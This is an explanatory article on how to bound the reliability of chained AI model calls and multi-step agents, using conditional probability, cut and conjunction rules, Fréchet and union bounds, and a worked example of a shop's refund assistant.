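# Probabilistic Reliability Guarantees for Chained AI Model Calls and Agent Steps

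## What does it mean to guarantee that an AI system usually behaves a certain way?

A probabilistic reliability guarantee is a statement that a system meets a requirement with at least a given probability whenever a given condition holds. Engineers have long worked with such statements. For example, the US aviation regulator has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Software built on language models is nowhere near that level, and it usually consists of several parts that depend on one another. A test can show that one part works 97% of the time. Probability theory can then be used to work out what this implies for the whole system, but the answer depends on what exactly the 97% means.

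A model call is a single request to a language model, which takes in text, such as an instruction, a customer's message or a document, and returns text. An agent is a program in which a model acts over many turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes agents as calling tools, changing the state of other systems and adapting to the results. An agent step is one such turn, for example a database search or a payment. Two calls or steps form a chain when one works from the output of the other.

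### Why the same request can give different outputs

A language model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the software should always pick the most likely token, so identical requests should give identical text.

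A model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because the load on the server varied. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum, and the server changes that order depending on how many requests it is processing together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. When the researchers used arithmetic routines whose order of addition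 does not depend on the load, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Agents have further sources of variation. A tool may return a different result or take longer on the next call, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus point out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). Providers may also replace the model behind an unchanged name, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists among the reasons outputs change. Replacement is more serious than the other sources because it changes the system itself, so a guarantee established for the old model may not hold for the new one.

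### The form of a guarantee

Write A for a condition and B for a requirement. A guarantee is a statement of the form

P(B|A) ≥ 1 − ε

where P(B|A) is the conditional probability of B given A. The number ε is the failure allowance, the largest probability of failure that the guarantee permits.

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 customer requests, 200 of which ask for a refund, and its system finds the right order for 194 of those 200. Let A be "the request asks for a refund" and B be "the system finds the right order". Then P(B|A), the probability of B given A, is 194/200, or 0.97. The other 800 requests don't affect this probability. In general, P(B|A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which here is 0.194/0.2.

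This is different from the probability that a request either does not ask for a refund or gets the right order. By that measure the system scores 994 out of 1,000, and it would still score 900 if it failed on half the refund requests, because most requests are about something else. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor make the same point with penguins in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990). Normally a bird either is not a penguin or flies, but it does not follow that penguins normally fly.

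The ratio is undefined when A never happens. Many authors then set P(B|A) to 1 by convention. In *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P*, Gilio sees no clear rationale for this convention and treats conditional probability as a basic notion instead of a ratio. The choice matters little for a tested system, because a condition that never occurs in testing produces no evidence.

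Current work on agents uses the same form. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a contract with preconditions on the starting state and hard constraints that the agent must never break. An agent satisfies the hard part of the contract at level p if, given the preconditions, it keeps every hard constraint on every turn of the session with probability at least p. Here A is the preconditions, B is unbroken compliance and 1 − ε is p. B is demanding, because a single breach, even on the fortieth turn, fails the whole session. The agent may break soft constraints, provided that with probability at least p it recovers within a fixed number of turns.

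### Averages and individual inputs

The figure of 0.97 above came from counting requests, so it is an average, and systems that behave very differently can have the same average. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 refund requests concern gifts, where the person writing is not the person who placed the order. A "gift-blind" order finder always succeeds on the 970 ordinary requests and always fails on the 30 gift requests. An "erratic" one has a 3% chance of picking the wrong order on any request. Both are 97% reliable on average. Resubmitting a gift request to the gift-blind finder never works, whereas a second attempt with the erratic finder very probably will.

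To state the difference exactly, let r(x) be the probability that a step succeeds on one particular input x, counting only the system's own randomness. Two kinds of guarantee are then possible:

- A **population guarantee** requires the average of r(x) to be at least 1 − ε, with each input weighted by how often it occurs among inputs that meet condition A.
- A **per-input guarantee** requires r(x) to be at least 1 − ε for every single input that meets condition A.

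With ε = 0.03, the erratic finder meets both guarantees, but the gift-blind finder meets only the population guarantee. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, use the per-input guarantee for programs that draw random numbers. From every starting state that meets the precondition, the program must miss its postcondition with probability at most β. Statisticians make the same distinction between marginal coverage, which is averaged over the population, and conditional coverage, which must hold for each input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who gives each patient a likely range for the fall in their blood pressure. If the ranges only have to be right for 95% of patients on average, they could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for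 enough older patients.

A per-input guarantee implies the population guarantee, because an average of numbers that are all at least 0.97 is at least 0.97. But a population guarantee does not imply a per-input one. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a model that is 99% reliable on easy inputs and 50% reliable on hard ones; if one input in 25 is hard, the average is still 97%. A population guarantee also depends on the mix of inputs. If gifts rise from 3% to 30% of refund requests after Christmas, the gift-blind finder's reliability drops to 70% even though the finder itself hasn't changed, while the erratic finder's stays at 97%.

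Making the system deterministic does not help. If identical inputs always give identical outputs, r(x) can only be 0 or 1, so a per-input guarantee of 97% holds only if the step never fails. A figure like 97% then makes sense only as an average over a population of inputs.

Real systems fall somewhere between the two order finders, and rerunning the same tasks shows where. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, with five runs per task. They scored each task by (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, the gift-blind finder would average 1 and the erratic finder about 0.88. The agents were only modestly consistent, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so a good part of their failures must be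 erratic. The mix of consistent and erratic failures varies with the task. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about a table of penguins, the models were more consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. The reverse was true for questions about logical fallacies.

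Anyone relying on a system would prefer the per-input guarantee, but it is hard to get. Testers can rerun one request a thousand times, but they cannot do this for every request a customer might send, and an untested request may fail even if the tested ones gave good results. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem that shows this difficulty for prediction ranges like the doctor's. Without assumptions about the data, a method that guarantees coverage for each individual input must give ranges of infinite expected length, except at inputs that recur with positive probability.

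A compromise is to protect every group above a certain size. A population guarantee already does this to a degree. If at most 30 of every 1,000 requests fail, then a group that makes up 100 of them contains at most 30 failures, a failure rate of at most 30%. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction ranges, essentially the only way to improve on this weak protection without assumptions is to tighten the overall guarantee until this crude count is good enough. Tests of AI steps therefore normally yield population guarantees, and a per-input guarantee needs a further argument about how the system works.

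### Reliability and confidence

A guarantee based on testing has a second percentage, the confidence level, which is easy to confuse with the reliability percentage. Suppose testers draw 1,000 refund requests at random and the order finder fails on 20. The observed success rate is 98%, but a different 1,000 requests would have given a somewhat different rate. A standard calculation lets the testers report that reliability is at least 97%, at a confidence level of 95%.

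The 97% describes the order finder, while the 95% describes the testers' method. If many teams each drew their own sample and did the same calculation, at least 95% of them would report a true bound. The 95% is not the chance that the next customer's order turns up. More testing can raise the confidence level or tighten the bound, but it doesn't improve the order finder. An unlucky team's bound may be badly wrong. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that an unusual batch of data can make a method that is sound on average fail on nearly all later cases.

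Chance affects scores considerably at the sample sizes in common use. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 agent runs on a benchmark of software-repair tasks and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, even though the tasks stayed the same. A claim about future customers is also subject to error from the choice of test requests. NIST therefore distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has a larger margin of error.

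### A refund assistant

Consider a shop's refund assistant, with invented figures. Condition A is that a request comes from the tested population, meaning refund requests of the kinds, and in the proportions, that the shop used in its tests. An order-finding step reads the customer's message and searches the order database; B means that it finds the right order. A refund step takes that order, applies the shop's policy and instructs the payment system; C means that it issues the right refund. T means that the reply to the customer is polite. The shop has three population guarantees:

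- P(B|A) ≥ 0.97. Of 1,000 refund requests, the assistant finds the right order for at least 970 on average.
- P(C|A and B) ≥ 0.95. Of 1,000 refund requests for which it has found the right order, it issues the right refund for at least 950 on average.
- P(T|A) ≥ 0.98. Of 1,000 refund requests, at least 980 get a polite reply on average.

The failure allowances are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02. The guarantee for C covers only requests where the order-finding step has succeeded, not what the refund step does with a wrong order, so the shop should test the refund step on those requests. If testers typed in the correct order for every request, including gifts that the order-finding step would have got wrong, they would measure the refund step on a different and perhaps harder set of requests. The guarantee for T covers all refund requests, and a customer can get a polite reply with the wrong amount.

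Such a system could realistically make mistakes with money. Rabanser and colleagues ran their agents on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

### Cut, conjunction and disjunction

Three rules combine guarantees of this kind.

- **Cut:** from "given A, usually B" and "given A and B, usually C", infer "given A, usually C". The assistant usually finds the right order, and with the right order it usually issues the right refund, so refund requests usually end in the right refund.
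- **Conjunction:** from "given A, usually B" and "given A, usually C", infer "given A, usually B and C". With T in place of C, refund requests usually get both the right order and a polite reply.
- **Disjunction:** from "given A, usually C" and "given A′, usually C", infer "given A or A′, usually C". If A′ stands for cancellations, and these too usually end in the right refund, then so do requests that are one or the other.

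The rules come from logics of "normally" and "usually" that are decades older than language models. In the philosopher Ernest Adams's logic of "if" sentences, as Gilio describes it, "if A then B" means that P(B|A) is at least 1 − ε for every positive ε. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains that an inference passes Adams's test if its conclusion becomes as probable as one likes once its premises are probable enough.

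Kraus and colleagues reached the same rules in artificial intelligence, while trying to describe sensible conclusions that new information can overturn. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, but takes that back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The gift-blind order finder fits this pattern, since it usually succeeds on refund requests but never on refund requests for gifts. The penguin example also shows why the second premise of cut needs "given A and B" and not just "given B". With only "given B", we could wrongly conclude that penguins usually fly, because penguins are birds and birds usually fly.

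Kraus and colleagues defend cut with an example about a horse race. If someone expects rain tonight and thinks that Fireball should normally win tomorrow if it rains, they presumably expect Fireball to win. Kraus and colleagues accept that a conclusion reached this way is as secure as its assumptions, with no loss along the chain. But they note that cut fails if "normally" means that a conditional probability exceeds some fixed number below 1, which is the kind of claim a guarantee of 0.97 makes. With fixed numbers, the three rules still produce guarantees, but the new failure allowance can be larger than either of the old ones, by an amount that depends on the rule.

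## How reliable is a result when one step works from the output of another?

In the refund assistant, the refund step works from whatever order the order-finding step picked. If the shop's figures are exact, then out of 10,000 refund requests the assistant finds the right order for 9,700 and issues the right refund for 95% of those, or 9,215. On the other 300 requests, the refund step starts from a wrong order, and the shop has no figure for how often the refund is still right. The assistant's reliability is therefore between 92.15%, if all 300 of those refunds are wrong, and 95.15%, if all 300 are right.

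### The bound for two steps

The same count works for any figures. Write y for P(B|A), the probability of finding the right order, and x for P(C|A and B), the probability of the right refund once the order is right. Write u for P(C|A and not B), the probability of the right refund after a wrong order. The law of total probability, which adds up the probability of a result over separate cases, then gives

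P(C|A) = xy + u(1 − y)

Since u lies between 0 and 1,

xy ≤ P(C|A) ≤ xy + 1 − y

Gilio proves that every value in this range is compatible with the given x and y, so neither end can be tightened without more information. A chain's reliability is at the bottom of the range if a wrong order always leads to a wrong refund (u = 0), and at the top if it never does (u = 1).

The shop's real figures are minimums, not exact values. The lower bound still holds, because xy can only rise when x or y rises, so the shop can guarantee P(C|A) ≥ 0.9215. The upper bound of 0.9515 no longer holds, because both steps might be better than their guarantees, and the assistant could even be right every time.

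In terms of failure allowances, cut turns ε₁ for the order and ε₂ for the refund into

1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) = ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂

For the refund assistant, this is 0.03 + 0.05 − 0.0015, or 0.0785. We subtract 0.0015 because the refund step's 5% applies only to requests that arrive with the right order. Bourne and Parsons gave the plain sum ε₁ + ε₂ in 1998, and Gilio compares the two formulas using an example about a party. If Linda comes, Steve comes too with probability at least 0.8, and if both come, the party is quiet with probability at least 0.9. So if Linda comes, the party is quiet with probability at least 0.72, while the plain sum gives only 0.70. When both allowances are small, the difference hardly matters, and the plain sum gives the more cautious guarantee.

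Multiplying x by y is valid even if the two steps don't fail independently, because x is the refund step's success rate on requests where the order is already right. Independence would matter if x were the step's success rate on requests in general. If the requests with easily found orders are also the ones with simple refunds, x already reflects that.

The argument also works for per-input guarantees. If the order-finding step succeeds with probability at least 0.97 on every request, and the refund step succeeds with probability at least 0.95 on every request that comes with the right order, then the chain succeeds with probability at least 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215 on every request. Program logics have a rule of this kind for code that runs in sequence.

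### Recovery from a wrong intermediate result

How far a chain's reliability is above the floor depends on u, the rate at which it recovers from an earlier error. A wrong order usually leads to a wrong refund, but the customer may have bought the same mug twice, so that the wrong order still gives the right amount on the right card. Or the refund step may detect that the order lists a kettle while the customer's message is about a mug, and search again. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) covers such recovery in chains of agents under attack. The usual formula for the chain's failure rate assumes that no later agent makes up for an earlier agent's error. If later agents sometimes do, the formula gives only an upper limit on failure.

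The shop could measure u by feeding wrong orders to the refund step. If at least 40% of them still ended in the right refund, the floor would rise by 0.4 × 0.03, from 0.9215 to 0.9335. No measurement of u could raise the floor above 0.9515, because the range is 1 − y wide. Measuring u can raise the floor much more when the earlier step is weak. If the order finder were right 70% of the time, the floor would be 0.665 and the ceiling 0.965.

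The range also depends on how the shop defines success at the order-finding step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a definition under which a step succeeds if it leaves at least one way for the task to succeed. If B is defined this way, the right refund can never follow a failure of B, so u is 0 and the reliability of the chain is exactly xy. However, nobody can tell at the time whether a successful continuation exists. A tester can check "the order number is correct" on the spot, but that definition leaves a gap between the floor and the ceiling.

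### Longer chains

Suppose a chain has n steps with requirements B₁ to Bₙ. The chain rule of probability breaks the probability that every step succeeds into a product:

P(B₁ and … and Bₙ|A) = P(B₁|A) × P(B₂|A and B₁) × … × P(Bₙ|A and B₁ and … and Bₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the reliability of one step, given that all the steps before it have succeeded. Lin and colleagues point out that the equation is exact however the steps depend on one another. If the i-th factor is at least 1 − εᵢ, the whole chain succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ), and any recovery from a failed step adds to that probability.

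Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, derive a lower bound of this form for a model that solves a problem in stages and keeps its intermediate results. They also describe a process that exactly reaches this bound, in which every step only just meets its minimum and no error is repaired. The product is therefore the best possible lower bound for any number of steps.

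Ten steps at 0.99 each give a lower bound of about 0.904 on the reliability of the whole chain, and a hundred steps give about 0.366. Whether the reliability of real agents declines this way is an empirical question. A 95% guarantee over 20 equally reliable steps requires each step to fail with probability at most 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%.

*Raven* (2026), which describes a system that plans a task and hands the parts to different agents, adds the allowances instead of multiplying the reliabilities. If any step in a chain fails, exactly one step is the first to fail. The fifth step is the first to fail only if the four before it succeed and it then fails, which has probability at most ε₅. The probability that any step fails is therefore at most the sum ε₁ + … + εₙ. This proof doesn't need independence either. For ten steps at 0.99, the sum gives a lower bound on reliability of 0.90,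 almost as good as the product, but for a hundred steps it gives 0.

### Multiplying success rates from separate measurements

The chain rule multiplies each step's success rate, measured only over runs in which every earlier step was correct. If testers instead measure each step over all runs, including those in which an earlier step has already gone wrong, the product may be too high or too low. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying the overall rates gives a quarter. But the chain works half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never works if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

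They also work out the size of the error. Let p be a step's overall success rate, q its success rate after a correct history, and R the probability that all the earlier steps succeed. Let ρ be the correlation between success at this step and success at all the earlier ones. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if the two are independent. Then

q − p = ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R)

The last factor grows as R falls. For a step with p = 0.95 and a correlation of 0.1, the difference is about 0.004 when the earlier steps succeed 97% of the time, and about 0.044 when they succeed 20% of the time. A weak dependence can therefore have little effect in a chain of two steps but a considerable effect towards the end of a long one.

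If early mistakes make later ones more likely, ρ is positive and the product of the steps' overall success rates underestimates the chain's reliability, which errs on the safe side. Lin and colleagues found a positive correlation for both models they tested in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In chains of questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four set-ups. The correlation can also be negative, in which case the product would overestimate reliability. For example, long messages from customers may make the order easier to find but the refund harder to work out, because they often describe an exception to the usual policy.

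Some published bounds explicitly assume independence. In the first version of Bhardwaj and colleagues' agent contracts, the lower bound on a chain's reliability was the product of each agent's reliability and each handoff's probability of success. Four requirements on how the contracts fit together were enough for agents that always keep their contracts. For agents that usually keep them, the bound also required the agents and handoffs to meet their conditions independently.

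### Why two good test results may guarantee nothing

Overall success rates come from runs of the real chain, but often a step has only been tested on its own, with inputs that somebody else chose. Suppose the shop, which sells made-to-order furniture, buys its refund step from a supplier. The supplier tested the step on 10,000 requests, each with the right order attached, and the step issued the right refund for 9,900. Let B now mean that the refund step has the right order, wherever the request comes from. The supplier's result is then P(C|B) = 0.99.

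Of those 10,000 requests, 100 were about made-to-order goods, for which the shop keeps the customer's deposit. The refund step got all 100 wrong but still scored 99%, because it got the other 9,900 right, and those were about ordinary goods. In the furniture shop, the assistant could find the right order every time and still issue the wrong refund every time. P(B|A) would be 1 and P(C|B) would be 0.99, but P(C|A) would be 0.

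Logicians call the faulty inference here transitivity. It goes from "given A, usually B" and "given B, usually C" to "given A, usually C", as when we conclude that penguins fly because penguins are birds and birds usually fly. Cut differs only in its second premise, which is "given A and B, usually C". *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities* (Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo, 2015) shows that even if P(B|A) and P(C|B) both equal 1, P(C|A) can be anything from 0 to 1. When both equal 1, this requires A to have probability zero among the cases where A or B holds, which the paper's theory allows because it treats conditional probability as basic. For scores just below 1, such as the supplier's 99%, P(C|A) can still be anything from 0 to 1 without A having probability zero.

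### How much of the test resembled the real use?

The supplier's test guarantees nothing because only 1% of it consisted of the shop's kind of request. If the share had been larger, the failures could not all have fallen among those requests. Let a be P(A|B), the share of the test population made up of cases like the shop's, in the proportions the shop receives them.

The test cases that succeed are either like the shop's own or not. Those unlike the shop's own make up only 1 − a of the test population, so at most that much of the success can come from them:

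P(C|B) ≤ P(A and C|B) + (1 − a)

The successes among cases like the shop's own therefore make up at least P(C|B) + a − 1 of the test population. Dividing by a, the share of such cases, gives their success rate:

P(C|A and B) ≥ (P(C|B) + a − 1)/a

When the right-hand side is negative, the floor is 0. This bound is the numerical form of a rule called cautious monotony, which lets us infer "given A and B, usually C" from "given B, usually C" and "given B, usually A". The floor can also be written as 1 − ε/a, where ε is the failure allowance from the test, so the allowance grows in inverse proportion to the share a.

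If requests like the shop's make up a tenth of the supplier's test, then P(C|A and B) is at least (0.99 + 0.1 − 1)/0.1 = 0.9. In the count of 10,000, 1,000 requests are of this kind and 100 requests fail overall, so at least 900 of the 1,000 succeed. If requests like the shop's make up a hundredth of the test, all 100 of them could fail, so the lower bound is 0.

The cautious monotony rule provides the premise that the cut rule needs. If an order finder is right at least 97% of the time and a refund step scored 99% in the supplier's test, the lower bounds are as follows.

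| Share of the test like the shop's own cases (a) | Floor for the refund step, P(C\|A and B) | Floor for the whole chain, P(C\|A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.960 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.951 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.873 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.485 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Applying two rules in a row gives the best possible bound for the whole inference. Gilio and colleagues derive that bound directly and get the same figure.

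The formula applies when the real cases are part of the test population, but often the two populations contain the same kinds of input in different proportions. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate apps and websites, gives a more general bound. It uses K, the largest ratio, across all possible inputs, of an input's frequency in real use to its frequency in the test. A step that fails on a share ε of the test fails on at most K × ε of real inputs. If the real cases are a share a of the test, each is 1/a times as frequent in real use as in the test, so K is 1/a and the bound is the same as before.

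The gift-blind order finder shows that this bound can be exact. When gifts rise from 3% to 30% of requests, K is 10 and the finder's failure rate rises tenfold. If real use includes an input that the test could never have contained, no finite K exists and the bound does not limit the failure rate.

These floors assume the worst, that the failures fall on exactly the cases the shop cares about. The shop can check whether they do with more detailed test results. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) presents a method that estimates how a model's error varies with chosen features of the input, such as a patient's age and race, and then averages that error over the worst-served group of a given size. Suppose the refund step fails on 1% of test requests overall. Cautious monotony allows a failure rate of up to 10% for a group that makes up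 a tenth of the test. But if the worst tenth, sorted by product type and payment method, fails only 3% of the time, then any group at least that large that differs only in those features fails at most 3% of the time. The method can also find the smallest group size for which the worst case is still acceptable. It does not protect against differences that the chosen features miss, so a supplier who did not record whether customers had paid a deposit would not have found the problem with made-to-order furniture.

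### The inputs a step meets inside the chain

Developers can also create this mismatch themselves, since they commonly test a step on clean reference inputs and then run it on the output of their own earlier steps. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on agents that carry out a research project in seven stages, from reading the literature to writing the paper. Each agent worked either from its own earlier results or from reference material based on a published paper, supplied at each stage. With the reference material, the three agents' scores for carrying out the experiments were 19.5, 31.4 and 18.9 points higher out of 100.

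Those scores rate quality, so they can't be used as probabilities in the cut formula. Better inputs may not explain all of the rise, because in the second mode each stage also had a fresh workspace and its own time limit. Still, anyone who had tested the stages only separately would have expected much better experiments than the agents produced on their own.

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of failure. They asked coding agents to build a seven-stage analysis that starts from videos of fruit flies and ends with a statistical comparison of their behaviour. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 solved the final stage when given it as a separate task, but no agent passed it in any trial of the full pipeline. Correcting only the weakest stage, the tracking of the flies' bodies, still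 produced no passes. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all the earlier stages with correct ones, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed the final stage in two trials out of three, and OpenAI's Codex in one out of three. Bad inputs had therefore caused much of the failure.

Other stages got worse for a different reason. One of them trains a model to locate 21 points on each fly's body, and the researchers could grade it without using the results of any earlier stage. Claude Code's average score on it still fell from 1.376 as a separate task to 0.702 in the full pipeline, below the pass mark of 1. When they had to build the whole pipeline, the agents wrote simpler solutions, trained their models for less time and often saved files in the wrong format. These models are now several versions old, and each figure rests on three trials. Still, correct input does not ensure that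 a step performs as it did in its own test, so the value of x in the cut rule has to come from the step as it runs in the chain, with the same instructions, workload and history.

Even the form of the handoff can change x. Liu and colleagues gave models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when the prompt left out the first problem, and 57.2% of the time when it included the first problem's answer. The prompts also gave different instructions, so the answer may not have caused the improvement. Whatever the cause, a guarantee for a chain cannot rely on a value of x measured with a different prompt.

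In an agent that takes many steps, each action affects the next input, so the agent can reach situations its tests didn't cover. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move to a target viewpoint in about 30 decisions. In situations taken from an expert's route, the model chose the expert's move 72.1% of the time. When it had to navigate on its own, it reached the target in only 9.4% of attempts. The paper attributes this to accumulating errors and to training that never showed the model how to recover after leaving the expert's route.

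The model achieved 9.4%, far above the less than 0.01% that the product formula gives (0.721 multiplied by itself 30 times). Many of the moves that differed from the expert's must have been harmless or reparable. GUI-Libra's bound for many steps allows for harmless differences. It starts from the mismatch with the demonstrated actions, subtracts the share of actions that were valid but different, and multiplies the result by the number of steps and by K. Testers who only compare moves with an expert's do not know that share, and they do not know K until they have watched the agent act on its own.

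## How likely is it that several requirements all hold at once?

By the cut rule, the refund assistant issues the right refund for at least 92.15% of requests, and it replies politely to at least 98%. Suppose these figures are exact, so that out of 10,000 requests, 785 get a wrong refund and 200 get a rude reply. If no request gets both, 985 requests have a failure and 9,015 have none. If all 200 requests with a rude reply also get a wrong refund, only 785 have a failure and 9,215 have none. The probability of a right refund with a polite reply is therefore between 0.9015 and 0.9215, depending on how much the failures overlap.

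### The bounds for two requirements

For any two requirements B and C, let x be P(B|A) and y be P(C|A). Both are now overall rates among the requests that meet A, whereas the cut rule used the refund step's success rate only where the order was right. Adding x and y counts the requests that meet both requirements twice, so

P(B and C|A) = x + y − P(B or C|A)

The last term is at most 1, so the left-hand side is at least x + y − 1. It also can't be negative, and it can't be larger than x or y. Hence

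max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ P(B and C|A) ≤ min(x, y)

These are the Fréchet bounds, which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived in 1935, although George Boole's work of the 1850s already implied them. Gilio notes that every value in the range is compatible with the given x and y. For the refund assistant, the left and right columns below reach the two ends of the range, and the middle column shows independent failures for comparison. All three columns have 785 wrong refunds and 200 rude replies.

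| Out of 10,000 requests | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures coincide as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right refund, polite reply | 9,015 | 9,031 | 9,215 |
| Right refund, rude reply | 200 | 184 | 0 |
| Wrong refund, polite reply | 785 | 769 | 585 |
| Wrong refund, rude reply | 0 | 16 | 200 |

The shop's real figures are minimums, so only the lower bound, P(C and T|A) ≥ 0.9015, is guaranteed. This guarantee also covers the right order, because the 0.9215 figure counts only requests with both the right order and the right refund.

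The conjunction rule adds the failure allowances to get 0.0785 + 0.02 = 0.0985. Unlike cut, it doesn't subtract a small product, because the 2% applies to all requests and every rude reply could go to a customer whose refund was right. If the shop knew that at least 98% of customers *with the right refund* get a polite reply, it could multiply to get a floor of 0.9215 × 0.98, or about 0.9031. The same bounds hold for per-input guarantees.

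### More than two requirements

Suppose there are m requirements, with failure allowances ε₁ to εₘ. As with the steps of a chain, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the failure rates, because the sum counts every request that fails somewhere at least once. This is the union bound, and it gives

P(all m requirements hold|A) ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + … + εₘ)

or 0 if the right-hand side is negative. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, shows that such bounds are sharp by laying the events out as strips along a line of length 1 and moving pieces of them around. The drawing below does this for three requirements that each fail on a tenth of requests. Each column is a tenth of the requests, and an x marks a failure.

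```
                 Failures spread out    Failures stacked up
Requirement 1    x . . . . . . . . .    x . . . . . . . . .
Requirement 2    . x . . . . . . . .    x . . . . . . . . .
Requirement 3    . . x . . . . . . .    x . . . . . . . . .
All three hold   no: 3   yes: 7         no: 1   yes: 9
```

On the left, the failures are spread over as many requests as possible, and reliability is 0.7, the lowest it can be. On the right, reliability is 0.9, the highest it can be, which equals the reliability of the weakest requirement. If the failure rates add up to 1 or more, spread-out failures can cover every request, so the lowest possible reliability is 0.

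The floor depends only on the sum of the allowances. Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017) point out in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* that knowing each event's probability gives no better upper bound on the union than knowing their sum. A shop that wants 95% reliability over 20 requirements can therefore divide a 5% allowance among them as it likes, for example by allowing 0.25% for each, or less for payments and more for tone.

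The next table compares the floor with the product of the reliabilities, which is the true figure if the requirements fail independently.

| Requirements | Reliability of each | Guaranteed floor | Product, if independent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.818 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.95 |

The floor is below the product by at most half the square of the sum of the allowances. If the allowances add up to 0.2, for example, the difference is at most 0.02. But for 20 requirements at 0.95 each, the floor is 0, so it guarantees nothing.

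### When the floor is zero

The floor for m requirements is above zero only if their failure rates add up to less than 1, so it is zero whenever their average reliability is at most 1 − 1/m. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of four components with a reliability of 0.75 each, for which the floor is zero. The threshold is 0.95 for 20 requirements and 0.99 for 100.

A zero floor shows only that the separate results are compatible with a system that never meets all the requirements at once. The actual system may do better. Suppose the shop has 20 rules for what replies must include, such as the amount, the date of payment and the returns address, but a word limit leaves room to follow only 19. If each reply breaks one rule, and each rule is broken equally often, then 95% of replies follow any given rule, but no reply follows all 20.

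Even then, the results guarantee something about near misses. Salako derives the sharp floor for meeting at least k of m requirements. If each has the same failure allowance ε, it is

1 − mε/(m − k + 1)

or 0 if that is negative. With 20 rules at 0.95, at least half of replies must follow 19 or more, and at least two thirds must follow 18 or more. A reply that follows fewer than 19 breaks at least two rules. Since replies break one rule each on average, at most half of them can break two.

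Testers can also avoid the zero floor by checking each rule only on replies that followed all the earlier rules. If each rule still scores 0.95, the chain rule guarantees that the probability of a reply following all 20 is the product of the scores, 0.358. In the word-limit example, every reply that follows the first 19 rules breaks the twentieth, so the twentieth rule would score 0.

If testers check all 20 rules on the same replies, they can count the replies that follow all of them. The Fréchet floor is for when they cannot, for example because different teams tested different rules on different samples.

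### Following several instructions at once

The separate rates have to be measured while the system is trying to meet all the requirements together. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, the newest from early 2025, on 216 writing tasks with one to ten extra instructions, such as including a keyword or using no commas. The instructions did not conflict, and the tasks stayed the same while instructions were added. As the number of instructions grew, the share of responses that followed all of them fell steeply. Accuracy on individual instructions fell too, so a failure rate measured with one instruction in the prompt can be too low for a prompt with ten. The condition A must therefore include the other instructions.

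The measured success rate also depends on how responses are scored. With five instructions, 57.4% of responses followed all five when programs checked each rule, compared with 81.5% when GPT-4o judged the same responses. By the programs' count, 42.6% of responses broke at least one instruction. The union bound then implies that the five failure rates add up to at least 42.6%, so the average instruction failed at least 8.5% of the time.

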